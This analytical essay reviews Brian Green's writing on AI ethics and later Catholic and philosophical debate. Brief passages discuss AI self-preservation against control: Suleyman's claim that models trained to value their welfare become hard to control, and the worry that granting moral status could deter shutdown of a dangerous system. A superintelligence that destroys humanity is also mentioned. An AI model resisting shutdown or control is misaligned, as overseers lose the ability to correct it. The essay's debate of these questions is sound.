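The best-known measurement of de-skilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. Researchers compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (summarized in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

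Zhou warns that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) notes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, which cannot show how large or lasting the harm is.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then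 to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the two periods without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. So if AI caused the loss in Poland at all, it may have been through a temporary lapse of attention. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small effect, since some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. There is even a little evidence that AI can teach this skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with such a tool later performed better colonoscopies, though they assessed only six doctors.

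Even a clear loss of skill in colonoscopy would be only indirect evidence about moral skill. There is no test for whether a decision was just comparable to the laboratory test that confirms a growth was an adenoma. Moral skill also involves wanting to do the right thing, and a doctor who misses more polyps has not become less caring. But both skills require attention. If people look less carefully when they expect a machine to find the polyp, they may also look less carefully for signs that a borrower is desperate or a patient is afraid. Researchers could test this fairly directly by giving welfare officers AI advice for several months, taking it away, and counting how often they overlook relevant facts in new cases.

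### Forged money and synthetic rubies

Green is agnostic about machine consciousness but leans towards no. He is sure that developers will build systems that seem conscious, and cites Duplex, Google's 2018 system for holding telephone conversations. But he sees no reason to think that a close imitation of consciousness is real consciousness, any more than forged money is real money or an actor is the famous person he plays. As a counterexample, he notes that synthetic rubies are real rubies because they consist of the same mineral as natural ones. He doubts that people can duplicate consciousness in this way but says he "cannot be certain".

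A forged banknote would still be a forgery if it matched a real one atom for atom, because whether money is real depends on who issued it. A ruby with the right composition is real wherever it came from. The forgery analogy therefore supports Green's doubt only if consciousness depends on origin, and he gives no reason to think it does. The ruby analogy does little to support machine consciousness either, since computers and brains are made of very different materials.

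Many people who believe in machine consciousness compare consciousness to addition instead. A pocket calculator really adds, although it has neither the origin nor the composition of a human brain, because adding is something a system does. On this view, a machine with the right internal processes would be conscious. But if consciousness is more like digestion, a computer could simulate it perfectly without being conscious. Green's examples don't address this disagreement, and conversation with a machine cannot settle it, particularly if its makers designed it to sound conscious.

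### Legal personhood

The law can recognize something as a person, with rights or duties, whether or not it is conscious. Corporations are legal persons in many countries, and so are some rivers. Green sees no reason why an AI could not become one, but he asks who would want it to. Corporate personhood shifts responsibility away from employees, and AI personhood could do the same for the people who build and use AI. Suppose a hospital's AI were a legal person with no money. A patient it harmed might win her case against it and collect nothing, while the AI's owner avoided liability. Green thinks the situation would be quite different if an AI could sue, as a river can sue a government or company. However, people have to speak for a river in court, and whoever spoke for the AI could be pursuing their own interests.

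Pope Leo XIV raised the same worry about responsibility on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he told AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. AFP (2026), in a Japanese report of the speech, added that he wanted developers of AI agents to be clearly responsible for what the agents do. This is a strong objection to using AI personhood to avoid responsibility, but it does not show that a machine could never deserve protection. Laws against cruelty protect animals without making them legal persons or excusing their owners.

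### Mistreating machines

Green's main argument against mistreating robots does not depend on whether they are conscious. According to virtue ethics, people become what they practise being, so someone who treats human-like things badly is practising cruelty and will become crueller. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, and Green offers no evidence that people who abuse robots go on to treat other people worse.

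Violent video games are a difficult case for Green. Players kill thousands of human-like figures, and if his argument is correct as it stands, they are all damaging their own moral character. He could reply that the effect depends on the attitude a person practises. Someone playing a shooting game with friends is usually trying to win and knows the violence is pretend, as an actor playing a murderer does. A man who screams insults at a voice assistant because it misheard him is really losing his temper, and he may then lose it more easily with his wife. This reply is plausible, but Green would have to give up the claim that treating human-like things badly is always corrupting.

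It also makes the machine's appearance less important. Engineers smash human-shaped dummies in test cars to save lives, and no one thinks worse of them for it. But a person who tormented a plain metal box because he believed it could suffer would be acting cruelly, even if he was wrong about the box. Green's wording covers only "human-like entities", so it would not protect a conscious machine that didn't look human. His argument also concerns only the abuser's character. If a machine could suffer, that would be a reason not to hurt it even if hurting it didn't change the abuser's character.

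In the later list, Green goes further and says that if people conclude that AIs "might be worthy of moral status", meaning that we might owe them consideration for their own sake, we should "err on the side of caution and give it". "Might" is a low bar, and he does not consider the consequences of being wrong. If a system had moral status, deleting or retraining it could wrong it, so people who mistakenly believed that it did might hesitate to shut down a dangerous one. In the same passage, he also makes the more modest demand that people treat machines well "or at least not abuse them".

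Anthropic has adopted something close to the modest demand. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that the company would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November, while allowing ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the rule is a precaution and does not grant them that status. The exception for fiction fits the distinction between playing at cruelty and practising it.

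Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects the idea of model welfare, arguing that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This is a serious objection to Green's advice to grant moral status in doubtful cases. It is a weaker objection to a rule against users abusing models, because a company can enforce that rule without training a model to value its own welfare. Green's original argument would support such a rule even if Suleyman is right that AI systems do not suffer.

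### Loneliness

Green describes a crisis of loneliness among young and old, and blames much of it on smartphones, social media and online games. His evidence is a British figure of 200,000 older people who had not talked with a friend or relative in more than a month. This shows that loneliness is serious, but it is poor evidence about its cause. Older people may be alone because their friends have died, because they cannot leave the house or because they cannot hear well, and Green doesn't show that phones had much to do with it. (Under payment-for-others, they are also the people most likely to receive nothing.)

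Green allows that AI companions might help but suspects that they would add to the problem, since people need deeper relationships. He says technology may help people to meet but should then "get out of the way". This is good advice for a teenager who talks to a chatbot instead of her friends, but less helpful to a widower who has nobody to call. Green would presumably answer that the widower needs visitors, and he does ask what religious communities could do, but the widower may still want a chatbot to talk to until visitors come.

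In the later list, Green gives addiction its own heading and blames people rather than machines for it. He writes that app makers design their products to exploit human weaknesses, and that all the students he talks to call themselves "addicted" to some app. If he is right about the cause, telling lonely people to put down their phones is not enough, and the companies also need to change what they build.

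### Intelligence and love

Green's last topic is whether people would become "second-class beings" beside machines that surpass them at everything. That would happen only if human identity depended on being the most intelligent. Sprinters still have a reason to run even though cheetahs are faster, and a person can value thinking without being the best thinker. People could still lose money, influence and prestige to smarter machines, but those losses would not make them less human.

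Green answers that the capacity "to love and be loved" matters more. A machine might one day seem more patient and attentive than any husband or friend, but that would not undermine his answer, because love does not work like a contest. A child does not want to exchange her mother for a better one, and her mother's love is not worth less because the woman next door is kinder. Green also says that the love of the AI we can foresee would be a sham. That claim depends on the question about consciousness that he left open, but his answer doesn't need it.

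The words "and be loved" may be the most important part of Green's answer. A view that bases human identity on intelligence already has trouble including newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, who cannot reason well but can still be loved. Because people can also love a robot or a teddy bear, being loved cannot be what sets humans apart from machines, though people who know they are loved may not need to be set apart.

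## Later versions, later Catholic teaching and citations

In *Ethical Issues in AI and the Role of the Vatican*, an October 2019 interview from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Green said that his AI ethics course covered sixteen areas of concern. The center's web version of the sixteen areas is dated 18 August 2020. Green presents it as an update of his 2017 web list, so some material that seems new compared with the 2018 article, such as the call for bans, predates it.

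### From twelve topics to sixteen

Green hoped in 2018 that his list was comprehensive, but in 2020 he said that he had only "attempted to point out some major ones", and he named surveillance, misinformation, international politics and AI governance as subjects that deserve more time. Two of the four extra headings cover new subjects, environmental effects and AGI with superintelligence. The other two come from separating moral de-skilling from automated ethics, and addiction from loneliness.

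Energy use now has its own heading, which it lacked in 2018. Green writes that the energy for training a model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and that it harms the climate if it comes from fossil fuels. He still thinks AI could be good for the environment on balance, if people don't simply use the energy it saves for something else. That condition is hard to meet. For example, if a data centre cuts the electricity it needs for each task by 15 percent but takes on 20 percent more tasks, it uses more electricity than before.

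In the 2018 article, Green thought that AI should perhaps stay out of certain moral decisions, but by 2020 he was less hopeful about keeping it out. Some systems, such as those used in cyberattacks and high-frequency trading, already act too fast for a person to intervene, so they will need some ethical standards. Giving the problem of machine ethics its own heading makes sense because solving it can make moral de-skilling worse, since people have less reason to practise making moral decisions as machines get better at making them.

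The biggest correction is to the definition of AGI, which in 2018 was another name for artificial consciousness. It now means AI that can do everything as well as the average human, and a superintelligence is an AI that exceeds that level. Green sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since an AI with more hardware can do more, faster. He warns that whenever *Homo sapiens* met another intelligent human species, that species either merged with ours, as the Neanderthals did, or died out.

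The disappearance of early human species is weak evidence about machines. Those species competed for the same food and land, which an AI would want only if its goals required them. But the warning takes seriously the danger that AI could harm people without anyone misusing it, just as those species disappeared without anyone misusing a tool. The article gave that danger one sentence. Green then partly withdraws the warning by adding that AI is a tool, so there may be ways to keep an ethical balance between humans and machines. He doesn't ask whether a system much cleverer than its users would remain a tool.

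His reason for bans is stronger, and the article's appeal to self-control does not refute it. People stumbled into the First World War and came close to nuclear war several times during the Cold War, so having a destructive power is dangerous whatever its owners intend. Green does not say which technologies to ban, but lethal autonomous weapons are an obvious candidate because he names them in the same passage. He also condemns surveillance products that help authoritarian governments find and oppress people, but he accepts security cameras in airports. Both may use the same face recognition, so a ban on certain uses would be easier to defend than a ban on the technology.

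In his discussion of dependency, Green moves from backup systems to competence. Children rely on adults to think for them, and so do some elderly people. Green writes that if the middle-aged adults who look after both groups come to rely on AI in the same way, there will be no human adults left.

### Müller's survey

The philosopher Vincent Müller's 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, covers many of the same subjects. A shorter version, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2021), leaves out employment because another chapter of the same handbook covers it. The table compares the longer version with Green's two lists on the subjects where their coverage differs most.

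| Subject | Green, 2018 | Green, 2020 | Müller, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and personal data | Hardly mentioned | Under malicious use | Own section |
| Manipulation and addiction | In passing | Own heading | Own section |
| Autonomous weapons | In passing | Under malicious use | Own section |
| Environment | Only as a benefit | Own heading | One paragraph |
| Superintelligent machines | In passing | Own heading | Own section |
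| Moral de-skilling | Shares a heading | Own heading | No section |
| Dependence on AI | Own heading | Own heading | No section |
| The human spirit | Own heading | Own heading | No section |

Müller counts something as a problem for AI ethics only if people do not readily know the right thing to do. Killing with AI is not such a problem in itself, but the question of whether it is ever permissible is one. This test would exclude much of what Green says about malfunctions and malicious use. It suits a philosopher looking for open questions better than it suits someone trying to warn the public. Most people already know that a company should not addict children to an app, and the difficulty is getting companies to stop. Müller himself expects powerful companies to resist any law that restricts them.

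Müller's treatment of privacy is much stronger than the 2018 article's. He describes companies that know more about people than people know about themselves, but hide what they collect and whom they sell it to. This is the reverse of Green's rule that the strong owe transparency and the weak have a right to privacy, so Green already had a principle for criticizing these companies.

Müller also discusses work more carefully. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that automation lets fewer people produce the same amount, but the extra wealth can increase demand enough to create other jobs. Farming employed over 60 percent of workers in Europe and North America in 1800 and about 5 percent in the EU by 2010, without leaving the rest idle. He adds that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that an age of leisure would arrive around 2030, but people are still working even though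 they have already reached the level of wealth Keynes had in mind.

That history is a reason to doubt Green's picture of millions of people with too much free time, although AI may replace mental as well as physical work and so leave fewer jobs to move into. Green's view of leisure is also unsettled. In 2018 he suspected that life had become "too easy" for people without a purpose. A year later, in the interview with the organization AI and Faith that the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics also published, he said that morality ought to become easier once people have met their basic needs, and quoted Bertolt Brecht's line that food comes first and morality second. He went on to say roughly that comfort makes goodness possible without making it likely, which would make the two remarks compatible.

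Müller supplies a standard, missing from Green's article, for answering Green's question "Who gets what?" He takes it from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls thought they would protect basic liberties and distribute goods to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Müller doubts that markets will produce this result with AI, because regulation is weak, monopolies form quickly, and governments find it hard to control international companies that do not need a factory in any particular country.

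Müller is as concerned about superintelligence as Green is in 2020, and he explains the danger better. He says that a very intelligent system need not be benevolent. It might have preferences that conflict with human existence, or destroy humanity because it did not care. Müller criticizes writers who treat intelligence as a single scale, but he thinks that even a small chance of extinction justifies the discussion.

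Müller opens his survey by warning about bad predictions, such as the fear that writing would destroy memory. He says it is predictably wrong to claim that a technology will fundamentally change human beings. Green's worries about moral skill and the human spirit are claims of this kind, and Müller's survey has no section on either. But earlier false alarms don't settle whether Green's worries are wrong. The colonoscopy trials show that researchers can test at least some claims about lost skill, and that the results may be mixed.

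### The citation record

On 19 May 2026 the journal's page for Green's article showed 11 citations and a combined 4,295 views and downloads. The page does not list the citing works, so the citation count cannot show whether they used the article as a general list of issues, for one specific claim or as theology. The count is also no basis for judging the article's influence.

Two works on closely related subjects do not cite Green. Pugeda's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Reflections from the Catholic Church* (2021) lists 48 references, including a later article from Scientia et Fides. Dorobantu's *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (2022) surveys how theologians have approached AI without mentioning him. Neither omission proves that theologians overlooked the article.

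### The work Green asked theologians to do

Green wrote in 2018 that theology had "much work to do" to prepare for AI, and he soon helped organize some of it. Green (2022), in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls meeting Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's Pontifical Council for Culture in April 2019, when Tighe was in Santa Clara for a meeting of Chinese and Western scholars. They began bringing together scholars from Catholic universities to discuss AI and, in a separate project, Catholic leaders in technology.

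In April 2022 the Journal of Moral Theology published a special issue on AI, which Green edited with Matthew Gaudet, a lecturer in engineering ethics at Santa Clara. According to Santa Clara University's *Gaudet and Green Co-Edit Special AI Issue*, Green thought that "almost no one in Catholic moral theology" was working on the subject. The issue returns to bias, poverty and robot personhood, and has separate articles on autonomous weapons and social control, neither of which had its own heading in the 2018 paper. It also includes *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology* (Green, Gaudet and colleagues, 2022), a joint discussion in which eleven philosophers and theologians take up creation, embodiment and the image of God, three topics Green had left out of his 2018 survey.

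Green's argument about human survival requires a reason to value humans in particular, and the image of God might provide one. Whether it does depends on what the image is, and Dorobantu sets out several rival answers. Noreen Herzfeld, who works in both theology and computer science, stresses relationships and thinks that AI will never be capable of authentic ones. Anne Foerst identifies the image with the task of caring for creation, which intelligent robots might choose to take on. On her view, a world without humans would still contain the image of God if robots cared for creation. The doctrine would then give Green no reason to value humans in particular, which is also the difficulty with his phrase "material, free, and rational creatures".

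The scholars' meetings led to a book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture. The group had planned to meet in March 2020, but the pandemic moved it online, where three working groups held monthly discussions until September 2022. Green was one of sixteen contributing authors, alongside four lead authors. The introduction cites him twice on the Church's long involvement with technology, using his 2017 article in *Religions* and a 2022 chapter on transhumanism rather than the 2018 survey.

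One chapter title, "Consciousness: A Sine Qua Non of Relationality and Intelligence", points to a disagreement with that survey. Green had separated intelligence from consciousness and was willing to call a machine intelligent while doubting that it could be conscious. If intelligence requires consciousness, an unconscious machine can't be more intelligent than people, however well it performs. That would remove the literal form of Green's worry about becoming "second-class beings", though people could still lose their jobs to the machine.

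Green also later became more explicit about his moral assumptions. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, he wants AI to respect freedom of speech and religion while recognizing that "objective moral truths do exist". His doubt in the 2018 article that people without work would "decide well" already required some such standard. Stating the standard raises the question of what an AI should do when a user freely rejects one of those truths.

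### The Vatican's note and Pope Leo's encyclical

The Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. Like Green, it holds that human worth does not depend on outperforming machines, but it grounds that worth in being made in the image of God. It also warns against idolatry, the worship of a human creation in place of God. This warning would still apply to a navigation app that made no mistakes, whereas Green's objection to treating Waze as a god was that it makes them.

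Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Green, a member of the Vatican's AI research group, discussed it in the Decode39 interview *Man and AI?*. He says that AI imitates human beings very closely but "will never truly be us". This sounds firmer than his agnosticism in 2018, but the two positions are compatible because a machine could be conscious without being human.

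Green told Decode39 that moral responsibility for AI stays with people, since an AI always works for someone. That would rule out using an AI's legal personhood to escape liability, which worried him in 2018. The principle is harder to apply when many people share control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a car's maker, its driver, its mechanic and the road authorities are already responsible for different things. Some philosophers fear that autonomous weapons will kill people without anyone being responsible. Müller replies that we don't assume someone is responsible for every event, and that the distribution of risk may matter more. Green's principle would be most useful to lawmakers, who could require a company to name the responsible person before it deploys a system.

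Green also says that pursuing profit can be compatible with Catholic teaching if companies subordinate it to human dignity and the common good. He observes that most technology companies try to meet some basic moral obligations because they expect to lose money if they behave too badly. But companies that behave well for that reason are still putting profit first, and will probably behave worse where misconduct costs them little or is hard to detect. Green accepts that laws are necessary because not everyone is ethical. He thinks the United States risks social damage by leaving large technology companies so free, while Europe's heavier regulation risks economic damage because Europe has no comparable companies of its own.

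In the encyclical, Leo writes of "disarming AI" and freeing it from the logic of an arms race. In 2018 Green quoted John XXIII on disarmament to argue that people's desires need reform, but better desires may not stop an arms race, because two governments that both want peace can each keep building weapons for fear that the other will. When asked whether Leo's goal was realistic, Green said that people lack the imagination to see good uses for their inventions and are not condemned to compete. He added that humanity will eventually destroy itself unless its ethics develops faster than its destructive power.

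Even a small yearly risk could build up as he says. If the chance of a war that ends civilization were 1 percent every year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five. To escape this, people have to keep lowering the yearly risk, but inspections or safer launch procedures can do that without governments becoming more ethical.
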